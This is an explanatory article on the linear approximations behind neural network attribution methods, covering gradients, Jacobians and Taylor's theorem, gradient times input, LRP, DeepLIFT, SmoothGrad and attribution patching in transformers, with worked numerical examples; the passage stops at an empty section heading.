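# Linear approximations behind attribution methods for neural networks

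## Derivatives, Jacobians and Taylor's theorem applied to a network

An attribution method gives each input or internal part of a neural network a number for how much it contributed to a particular output. Researchers use these numbers to find out which words in a prompt and which parts of a language model led to its answer. Testing every part of a large model by experiment takes too long, so many methods approximate the network near one input with a linear function and calculate the contributions from its coefficients. Gradient times input and attribution patching do this once. Integrated gradients does it at many points and adds up the results, and other methods keep whole matrices of derivatives.

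Linear functions are easy to explain because each input affects the output separately. If an output equals 3x + 2y, raising x by one adds 3, whatever the values of x and y. Neural networks generally lack this property because one input can change the effect of another. However, we can use calculus to find the linear function that best approximates a network near a given point, and an expression for the approximation error.

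### The parts of a transformer

Many of these networks are transformers. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models all use the decoder-only form of this architecture, although OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector, and predicts the next token.

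From then on, every token position carries one vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

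Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a key, W_K xⱼ, and a value, W_V xⱼ, from the stream xⱼ at position j, and a query, W_Q xᵢ, from the stream xᵢ at the receiving position i. The score is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which produces positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head then adds W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ to the stream at position i. All the heads in a layer run in parallel.

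An MLP layer computes W_out g(W_in x) separately at each position, where g applies the same fixed nonlinear function to each entry of W_in x. The entries of g's output are called neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

A normalization step precedes each attention or MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Models such as Llama 2 use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

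Much of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication and addition, for which a linear approximation is exact. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* lists five nonlinear operations: the attention softmax, the activation function g in the MLP neurons, the multiplication of value vectors by attention weights, the normalization step, and the output softmax.

### Activation patching

The researcher chooses a single number to explain, called the metric M. Nanda uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, should complete with "Mary". His metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend logit differences of this kind because they are a mostly linear function of the residual stream. A linear approximation is more likely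 to be accurate for a logit difference than for a probability, because a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Activation patching measures a component's effect on M by experiment. It needs an original input and a contrasting input that differs in one detail. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with three runs of the model. In the first, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the program saves the activations. In the second, the model receives "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the program replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run, then computes the later layers from there. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation carried information about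 the landmark.

Write a for the component's activation on the original input and a′ for its activation on the contrasting one. The patch direction is δ = a′ − a. Everything upstream of the component stays as the original input left it and everything downstream follows from the new value, so M becomes a function of this one activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, accordingly write the true effect of a patch as

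Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Each component needs its own forward pass, because computing M(a + δ) requires running the later layers on the altered activation, and overwriting two components in the same run gives only their joint effect. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, and patching every MLP neuron at every position takes about 31 million. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients to avoid running so many passes.

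Activations can be copied in either direction between a run on the prompt that produces the behaviour (the clean run) and a run on the altered prompt (the corrupted run). Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give a small example in which the two results differ. If component C responds only when A and B both do, restoring A alone in the corrupted run achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If C responds when either A or B does, the results are reversed.

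*PatchLens* goes too far in treating an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information sits elsewhere. In the example just given, A carries relevant information, but restoring it changes nothing. Backup heads can also hide a head's effect by taking over when a patch disables it; Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they compensate for about 70% of the lost effect. Researchers still grade linear estimates against activation patching, so an estimate can agree with it perfectly and miss the same effects.

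### Gradient and Jacobian

For a function of one number, the derivative is the slope. An activation is usually a vector, and then the slope depends on the direction of movement. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) starts from the directional derivative, the limit of

[M(a + εv) − M(a)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero. It gives the rate at which M changes when a moves in direction v. The gradient ∇M collects these rates for the coordinate directions, one partial derivative per entry of a. If M is differentiable, the rate in any other direction is the dot product ∇M·v, and the error of this linear prediction vanishes faster than the length of the step. Nothing in the definition covers a step of fixed size.

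When the output is a vector as well, the derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian J, with one row per output and one column per input. Take f(x, y) = (xy, x + y²) at the point (2, 3), where it equals (6, 11). The derivatives of xy are y and x, and those of x + y² are 1 and 2y, so

J = [[3, 2], [1, 6]].

For a step of (0.1, 0.1), the Jacobian predicts a change of (3·0.1 + 2·0.1, 1·0.1 + 6·0.1) = (0.5, 0.7). The function moves to (6.51, 11.71), a change of (0.51, 0.71), so the prediction is off by 0.01 in both outputs. In x + y², the error comes from the curvature of y², and a step in y alone would produce it. In xy, a step in x alone changes the output by exactly 0.3 and a step in y alone by exactly 0.2. The missing 0.01 is the product of the two steps and appears only when both inputs change. An attention head also multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, its attention weights and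 its value vectors, so a patch that changes both has an interaction effect that the sum of the separate effects leaves out.

Two simple Jacobians account for much of a transformer. A matrix multiplication Ax has the Jacobian A at every point. A function that treats each entry separately, as g does, has a diagonal Jacobian with the slopes of g along the diagonal. An MLP layer therefore has the Jacobian W_out D W_in, where D holds the slopes of the neurons at the current input. A neuron on a flat stretch of g has a slope near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the linear approximation, even if a larger change in its input would change its output substantially. This is called saturation, and it also occurs in softmax. With only two positions to attend to, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ of the difference between their scores. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye,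 2026) gives the slope of σ as σ(1 − σ), which is about 0.105 at a weight of 0.88 and 0.0003 at a weight of 0.9997.

### The chain rule and the backward pass

A network is a chain of functions. If f feeds into g, the Jacobian of the combination is the product of the two Jacobians, J_g J_f, with J_g taken at the value that f produced. For L layers this extends to

J = J_L · J_(L−1) · … · J_1.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output F(x) to the residual stream x, so the layer's Jacobian is I + J_F, where I is the identity matrix and J_F is the Jacobian of F. The Jacobian of two consecutive layers is (I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. These terms correspond, in order, to the routes that bypass both layers, pass through only the first, pass through only the second, and pass through both. Elhage and colleagues use similar algebra to break small attention-only models into end-to-end paths.

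Because the metric M is a scalar, the program can compute its gradient without multiplying these matrices together. It starts with the gradient of M with respect to the last activation, a row vector, and multiplies it by J_L, then by J_(L−1), and so on toward the input. Each step is a vector-matrix product. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) contrasts this with the opposite order, whose matrix-matrix products take much more computation. For a layer 1,600 entries wide, a vector-matrix product takes 2.6 million multiplications, compared with 4.1 billion for a matrix-matrix product.

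After every multiplication, the row vector is the gradient of M with respect to the activation at that depth, so one backward pass yields the gradient at every activation. For example, take a chain of single numbers with x₀ = 3, x₁ = x₀² = 9, x₂ = 3x₁ = 27 and M = 5x₂ = 135. Going backward, the derivative of M is 5 with respect to x₂, 5·3 = 15 with respect to x₁, and 15·2x₀ = 90 with respect to x₀. Computing the last derivative produces the other two along the way. Training uses these intermediate gradients only to compute the gradients of the weights, whereas attribution methods keep them. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The program also has to hold the forward activations in memory.

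A program can also apply the chain rule from input to output. This computes a Jacobian-vector product, Jv, which *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) describes as how the output changes when the input moves a little in direction v. Each run gives the change in every output for only one input direction, so a gradient over n inputs takes n runs.

Software computes these derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to a program one operation at a time. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) contrasts this with numerical differentiation, which introduces approximation errors. The gradient in an attribution method is therefore correct apart from rounding, but the linear approximation built from it can be inaccurate far from the point where the gradient was computed.

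### The Hessian and Taylor's theorem

Second derivatives measure how quickly the slope itself changes. The Hessian H of M is the square matrix that collects them. Its diagonal entries describe the curvature of M in each coordinate, and its other entries describe interactions between pairs of coordinates, like the one between x and y in the product xy. Taylor's theorem combines the pieces:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

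with ∇M and H both taken at a. The term ∇M·δ is the linear estimate on which attribution patching relies. The term ½ δᵀHδ accounts for curvature along the patch direction, and the remainder, which holds everything of higher order, shrinks with the cube of the patch's length as long as H changes smoothly along the way. A program can compute the Hessian-vector product Hδ without ever forming H, which matters because an activation with 1,600 entries has a Hessian with 2.6 million.

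In a blog post, g-w1 gets the linear term without Taylor's theorem by setting the slope equal to the change in the metric divided by the change in the activation, then multiplying both sides by the change in the activation. This is a good way to remember the formula, but it works less well as a derivation because division by a vector isn't defined and the terms that measure the error are missing.

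For M(a) = a² at a = 3, the gradient is 6 and the Hessian is 2. Different patches give:

| δ | True change | ∇M·δ | ½ δᵀHδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| −3 | −9 | −18 | 9 |

The last two columns add up to the true change in every row because the third derivative of a² is zero, which leaves no remainder. (M(a) = a³ does have a remainder. At a = 1 with δ = 1, the true change of 7 is the sum of a linear term of 3, a quadratic term of 3 and a remainder of 1.) Making the patch ten times smaller makes the linear term ten times smaller and its error a hundred times smaller. The patch of −3 sets the activation to zero, a common experiment called zero ablation, and the linear estimate there is twice the true change.

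With more than one coordinate, the error of the linear estimate depends only on the curvature along δ. Let the metric be the first output of the earlier f minus the second, M = xy − x − y², again at (2, 3). Its gradient is the row vector (1, −1) times J, which is (2, −4), and its Hessian is [[0, 1], [1, −2]]. For δ = (0.1, 0.1), the terms of δᵀHδ cancel, so the linear estimate of −0.2 is exact. For δ = (0, 0.1), the estimate is −0.4 and the true change is −0.41. The accuracy of an estimate from the same gradient can therefore vary from patch to patch.

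### Tiny changes, large replacements and shares

People use linear approximations to estimate the effect of a tiny change, to estimate the effect of a large replacement, and to divide an output among its inputs. For a linear function the three answers agree, which may be why they are easy to confuse. For example, 3x + 2y equals 12 at (2, 3). Its slopes are 3 and 2, so setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, and the natural shares are 6 and 6.

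The gradient gives the exact rate at which the output changes with the input, in the limit of tiny changes. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as the model's sensitivity to each element of the input. They distinguish this from importance, which they estimate by multiplying the gradient by the input. A saturated neuron barely responds to small changes in its input but can still matter a great deal to the model's output.

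For a large replacement, the gradient gives only an estimate of the effect, and the table above shows how far off it can be. Activation patching on that component measures the actual effect, so anyone who doubts the estimate can check it.

Dividing an output among its inputs has no such check. Take xy at (2, 3), where the output is 6. Setting x to zero removes all 6, and so does setting y to zero. Both measurements are correct, but they add up to 12. Slope times input gives 3·2 and 2·3, which also add up to 12. To divide exactly 6, a method needs a baseline, which is a reference input to measure changes from, and a rule for sharing what x and y produce only together. No experiment on the function could show that an equal split is correct, even though it seems fair. Shares that add up correctly also don't show what replacing an input would do. Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof by Bilodeau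 and others (2024) that integrated gradients and SHAP, which takes its sharing rule from game theory, can be unreliable at predicting how a model behaves when its input changes.

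## Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the input by the derivative of the metric with respect to that entry:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂M/∂xᵢ.

The formula follows from the linear estimate ∇M·δ. Setting the whole input to zero is a patch with δ = −x, so M(0) − M(x) ≈ −∇M·x. Reversing the signs gives

M(x) − M(0) ≈ ∇M·x = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂M/∂xᵢ,

and term i estimates how much M would fall if xᵢ alone became zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, present the method as this kind of Taylor estimate. The baseline is therefore an input of all zeros, although the user never chooses one. In a language model, the input at each position is the token's embedding vector, and the token's attribution is the sum over the entries of that vector. An embedding of all zeros doesn't normally correspond to any token, so this baseline is harder to interpret than a black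 pixel.

The patch is as large as the input, so a linear approximation may be inaccurate over that distance. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the exact effect of zeroing one entry as xᵢ times the average of ∂M/∂xᵢ as that entry moves from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input uses the derivative at the actual value instead of the average. For a², the average slope between 0 and 3 is 3, but the slope at a = 3 is 6, which is why the linear estimate for zero ablation was twice the true change.

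### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how gradient times input differs from the plain gradient. Capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ = $100,000 and x₂ = $1,000 are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient, which measures sensitivity, is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would add $1.05 to the final capital in the first investment and $10 in the second. Gradient times input, which measures contribution, gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final $115,000 came from the first.

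Researchers first multiplied the gradient by the input to make attribution maps of images look sharper. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image, since an edge in the photograph produces an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Pixels with the value zero also get no attribution, whatever their gradient. If zero stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognizes the ball. Smilkov and colleagues still think the multiplication makes sense when the aim is to divide up a total score.

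### ReLU networks without biases

In one class of networks, the attributions sum exactly to the output. These networks consist only of matrix multiplications and the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), with no added constants (biases). Multiplying the input by k > 0 multiplies every matrix product by k. Because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), it also multiplies every activation by k, so

f(kx) = k f(x).

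A function with this property is homogeneous of degree 1. Differentiating both sides with respect to k gives ∇f(kx)·x = f(x), and setting k = 1 gives

∇f(x)·x = f(x).

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, which holds wherever f is differentiable. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) applies it to ReLU networks. Since f(0) = 0, the attributions also satisfy completeness for a baseline of zero.

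For f = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (3, 1), the output is 8. Both ReLUs are active and the gradient is (3, −1), so the attributions are 9 and −1, which add up to 8. Even when the total is correct, an individual attribution can mispredict the effect of setting its input to zero. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 9, as its attribution of −1 predicts. Setting x₁ to zero switches off the first ReLU and leaves an output of 1, so the true effect is 7 and the attribution of 9 is too large.

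If scaling the input by α scales the output by αᵏ, the same differentiation gives ∇f·x = k·f. For the product xy, k = 2, so its attributions at (2, 3) added up to 12 when the output was 6. Attention scores have the same problem because the query and the key both depend on the input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360.

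Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that dividing gradient times input by k gives exactly the integrated gradients attribution from a zero baseline. This takes one gradient instead of the 20 to 300 that integrated gradients usually needs. To use this result, they removed the biases from ordinary networks before training and found that accuracy fell surprisingly little.

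### Biases and smooth activations

Most networks do have biases, and then scaling the input alone no longer scales the output. Scaling the input x and all the biases b together still does. Applying Euler's theorem to both at once gives the decomposition of Srinivas and Fleuret:

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b.

Gradient times input leaves out the second term, which can be large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and both terms are zero. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, the sum of 10.1 for the input and −10 for the bias. The input's attribution has risen by 10.1 while the output has risen by only 0.1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses both terms to build a matrix with one row per class. The last entry in each row is the bias term, and the others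 are gradient times input.

Smooth activation functions add a similar term even in a network without biases. In the linear approximation of an activation function g at its input z, the slope contributes g′(z)·z to the neuron's output. Srinivas and Fleuret call the remainder, g(z) − g′(z)·z, an implicit bias. It is zero for ReLU. Many transformers use GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Its slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density, so its implicit bias is −z²φ(z).

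At z = 1, a GELU neuron outputs 0.841, but slope times input gives 1.083. At z = −1, the neuron outputs −0.159, but slope times input gives +0.083, which has the wrong sign. The discrepancy never exceeds 0.30 for a single neuron, but a layer has thousands of neurons, and later weights can amplify their discrepancies.

### ε-LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks like a different kind of method. It treats the output value as "relevance" and passes it backward, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose unit j receives zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, applies the activation function f, and has relevance rⱼ. Under the version called ε-LRP, input i gets

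rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)),

where the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP is gradient times input with a different slope for each nonlinearity. If the relevance of unit j is mⱼf(zⱼ), where mⱼ is the multiplier passed back from later layers, and ε is negligible, then input i receives xᵢ Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · [f(zⱼ)/zⱼ] · mⱼ. Gradient times input has the same sum with f′(zⱼ) in place of f(zⱼ)/zⱼ. For ReLU, both slopes are 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. The two methods therefore give the same result if ReLU is the only nonlinearity, ε is negligible and the denominator in ε-LRP includes the bias.

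DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016 and revised in 2017, uses an explicit baseline x̄. It first runs the network on x̄ and records each unit's input z̄. Its Rescale rule then takes the slope at each activation function to be (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄), the average slope between the baseline and the actual value. The last step multiplies the result by x − x̄. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline matches ε-LRP if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, because z̄ and f(z̄) are then zero everywhere.

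Two one-neuron networks show how the attributions to x differ, with a baseline of zero for DeepLIFT:

| Method | Slope | tanh(x) at x = 2 | ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | 0.14 | 12 |
| ε-LRP | f(z)/z | 0.96 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) | 0.96 | 2 |
| Actual output | | 0.96 | 2 |

The sigmoid function violates the condition f(0) = 0 because it equals 0.5 at zero. As a result, f(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP produced no meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids. Their equivalence results also exclude networks that multiply activations together, as attention does, so LRP needs additional rules for transformers.

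They also prove that none of these methods can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. They measured how close the methods come by zeroing random sets of inputs and correlating the change in the output with the sum of those inputs' attributions. On a shallow sentiment classifier, all the methods gave the same attributions and the correlation was close to perfect, since each word contributed almost independently. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, every gradient-based method was poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

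### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 0.9, the gradient is 1, so the attribution is 0.9, which equals f(0.9) − f(0). At x = 2, the ReLU's input is −1, where its slope is 0. The gradient of f is therefore 0 and so is the attribution, although f(2) − f(0) = 1. The same is true for every x above 1.

The decomposition with biases still sums to the output, but it assigns the whole output to the outer constant 1 and nothing to the constant inside the ReLU. Srinivas and Fleuret reasonably prefer this to choosing a baseline, because the attribution to the input then doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. But the decomposition doesn't show what most people who ask about x want to know, which is that the output would have been 0 if x had been 0.

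DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the expected answer of 1. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is ½. The two minus signs in f cancel, and multiplying by x = 2 gives 1. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), also gives 1, by averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline to x.

With two inputs, saturation can also cause exact experiments to miss an effect. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), evaluated at (1, 1). Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so patching them one at a time gives each an effect of zero, as gradient times input does. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0.

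For their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognize DNA sequences that contain both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. On the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns.

### Shattered gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradients in deep ReLU networks can also be noisy. Such a network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, and its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took networks with random weights, a single input variable and 200 neurons per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values of the input between −2 and 2. Neighbouring values had similar gradients in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one value was almost no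 help in predicting the gradient at the next.

In their explanation, the gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path counts only if every neuron on it is active. They assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that, for any two inputs, a quarter of the layer's neurons are active for both. At each layer, a path that is active for one input then has a one-in-two chance of staying active for the other. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or about 0.00000006 for 24 layers.

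Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay to (3/4)ᴸ. Adding batch normalization and scaling each layer's contribution by a factor β slows it further, to roughly 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. These results are for untrained networks, and the researchers expect training to reduce the problem. Transformers also have residual connections and normalization, so the problem is probably milder in them than in plain networks, but the theorems don't cover them.

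Smilkov and colleagues found strong fluctuations in an image classifier. They added noise too faint to see to a photograph, in small steps, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives changed considerably along the way, although the classification stayed correct throughout. SmoothGrad, their remedy, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) Σₛ ∇M(x + ηₛ), with each ηₛ drawn from N(0, σ²).

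*SmoothGrad* reported the best-looking maps when the noise's standard deviation σ was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies per image. In a random sample of 200 images, it judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. The comparison was by eye, with no numerical score, so it is weak evidence that the maps describe the network more accurately. *AdaptGrad* (2024) later found that some of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, which by its measure accounts for up to 12.62% of a map.

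SmoothGrad solves saturation only if the noise reaches a sloped part of the function. In the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.2 would have to move x by five standard deviations to reach the slope, so the averaged gradient is still practically zero. Euler's theorem also no longer applies after smoothing, so the averaged gradient times the input generally doesn't sum to the output of a bias-free ReLU network.

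### Tests on language models

Edin and colleagues tested gradient times input on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The six datasets covered yes/no questions, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech, with 199 to 300 examples each. They replaced tokens with whitespace one at a time, from highest to lowest attribution, and averaged the fraction of the output that had been lost after each replacement. This average is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. Sufficiency is calculated the same way, but from lowest to highest attribution, so lower is better.

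They compared the method with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, AttnLRP (a version of LRP for transformers) and their own GIM, which modifies the backward pass through softmax, normalization and products. Averaging their comprehensiveness scores over datasets and models gives:

| Method | Gemma-2 | LLaMA-3 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
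| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| AttnLRP | not available | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GIM | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Gradient times input does very badly on Gemma-2, but on Qwen-2.5 it beats both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which were meant to improve on it. More worryingly, in 38 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, replacing the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage than replacing the ones it ranked highest. Over all 42, its comprehensiveness averages 0.35 and its sufficiency 0.59, whereas a random order would show no such gap on average. GIM averages 0.63 for comprehensiveness and 0.29 for sufficiency.

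These scores depend only on how the attributions rank the tokens, so a method cannot score better simply by producing larger numbers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes this problem in tests that use the attribution as the probability of keeping a token.

The comparison favours GIM in one respect, because Edin and colleagues used whitespace as its baseline, which matches the replacement in the test, while gradient times input has an implicit baseline of zero. The difference in baselines probably explains only part of the gap in scores. GIM's correction for products halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. When Edin and colleagues removed this correction, GIM's comprehensiveness for the smaller Gemma-2 model on the yes/no questions fell from 0.59 to 0.09, the same score as gradient times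 input.

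## Attribution patching as a linear estimate of interventions

Gradient times input estimates what happens when an input becomes zero. Attribution patching (AtP) applies the same calculation to activations inside the network, and uses each activation's value on a contrasting input instead of zero. In the notation of Zhang and Wang, the estimate of the true effect Δ is

Δ̂ = (a′ − a)·∇M(a).

### The algorithm

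The program runs the model on the original and contrasting inputs and saves the activations from both runs. It then runs one backward pass from M on the original input. For each component, it subtracts the original activation from the contrasting one, multiplies each entry of the difference by the corresponding entry of the gradient, and adds up the products.

The earlier chain x₁ = x₀², x₂ = 3x₁, M = 5x₂ had gradients of 90, 15 and 5 at x₀ = 3. With a contrasting input of x₀ = 4, M is 240 instead of 135, and the three activations give:

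| Activation | a | a′ | Gradient | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 3 | 4 | 90 | 90 | 105 |
| x₁ | 9 | 16 | 15 | 105 | 105 |
| x₂ | 27 | 48 | 5 | 105 | 105 |

The estimates for x₁ and x₂ are exact because computing M from them only involves multiplying by constants. The estimate for x₀ is too low because the slope of x₀² rises from 6 to 8 during the step.

The three estimates add up to 300, more than the metric's actual change of 105, because each activation carries the whole difference between the inputs. Estimates from the same layer can be added. Nanda points out that the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and a head's estimate is the sum over token positions. The estimates for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added, since part of the first head's effect may pass through the second.

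The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch. Nanda copies clean activations into the corrupted run, so he takes the gradient there. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, patch in the opposite direction. The direction affects the estimate. Moving x₀ from 4 back to 3 gives an estimate of −120, while the true effect is −105.

To rank components over many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates, so a component that raises M by 2 on one pair and lowers it by 2 on another scores 2. They define the component's exact contribution as the absolute value of the average effect, which is 0 here. They accept this mismatch because inaccurate estimates with opposite signs could cancel when averaged and hide an important component.

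### Cost

AtP takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting the backward pass as two, however many components there are. Patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes about 30,000 times as much compute, and patching every neuron takes nearly 8 million times as much.

Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a separate node. The language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion such nodes on a 1,024-token prompt. At 100 forward passes a second, patching every node separately would take about 310 days for a single prompt pair.

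Nanda concedes that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, because nobody has to patch so indiscriminately. A researcher can patch a head at all positions together, then look at single positions only if the head matters. This saves many passes but can miss a head whose effects at two positions cancel.

### Which activations it approximates well

Nanda compared the estimates with activation patching in GPT-2 Small, on the prompts about John and Mary. Choosing the right name in such a sentence is known as indirect object identification (IOI). The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most layers. They were bad for the whole residual stream and for the output of the first MLP layer.

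Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation works best for small changes. Normalization rescales the residual stream, so a patch's size matters relative to the rest of the stream, and a head's output is only a small part of it. He had expected the approximation to be almost exact for patches to the stream near the last layer, since little computation remains after them, but the final normalization made it inaccurate. He thinks that GPT-2 Small uses the first MLP layer as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so the points between two embeddings don't correspond to any token, and the metric need not change steadily from one embedding to the other.

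This was one task in one small model, and the good result for queries and keys doesn't hold everywhere. In Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, Kramár and colleagues found many important nodes that AtP ranked far too low on a prompt about cities and countries. Queries and keys were especially common among these nodes, mostly because of saturated attention weights.

Nanda also lists conditions under which he expects AtP to do well, though he calls the list wild speculation. They include patches near the end of a circuit, circuits that mainly move information between positions, and attention weights that change moderately, such as from 0.3 to 0.7. He expects AtP to fail when several activations have to change together, which patching them one at a time also misses.

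### Edge attribution patching

A component's output usually reaches many later components, and AtP gives one number for all these routes. To separate the routes, researchers treat the network as a graph in which an edge connects an earlier component u to a later component v that reads u's output.

The residual stream makes the estimate for an edge easy to derive. The input x_v that v reads is the sum of the token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Patching the edge means replacing u's output with its contrasting value in x_v only, while every other component continues to read the original. This changes x_v by u′ − u, where u and u′ now stand for the component's outputs. The linear estimate is therefore

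Δ̂(u→v) = (u′ − u)·∂M/∂x_v,

where the derivative includes only the influence that passes through v. Because x_v is a sum, all the edges into v share the same gradient, and one backward pass is enough for the whole graph.

Suppose u's output changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so that u′ − u = (−1, 1). Two later components and the unembedding receive this output as input. If the gradients at their inputs are (2, −1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), the three edge scores are −3, 0 and −1. Their sum, −4, is the AtP estimate for u as a whole.

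Nanda had already described this formula. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses it to find circuits, in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores every edge, averages the scores over prompt pairs, and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. It has 32,491 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, and activation patching would need a forward pass for each one.

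### Metrics with a zero gradient

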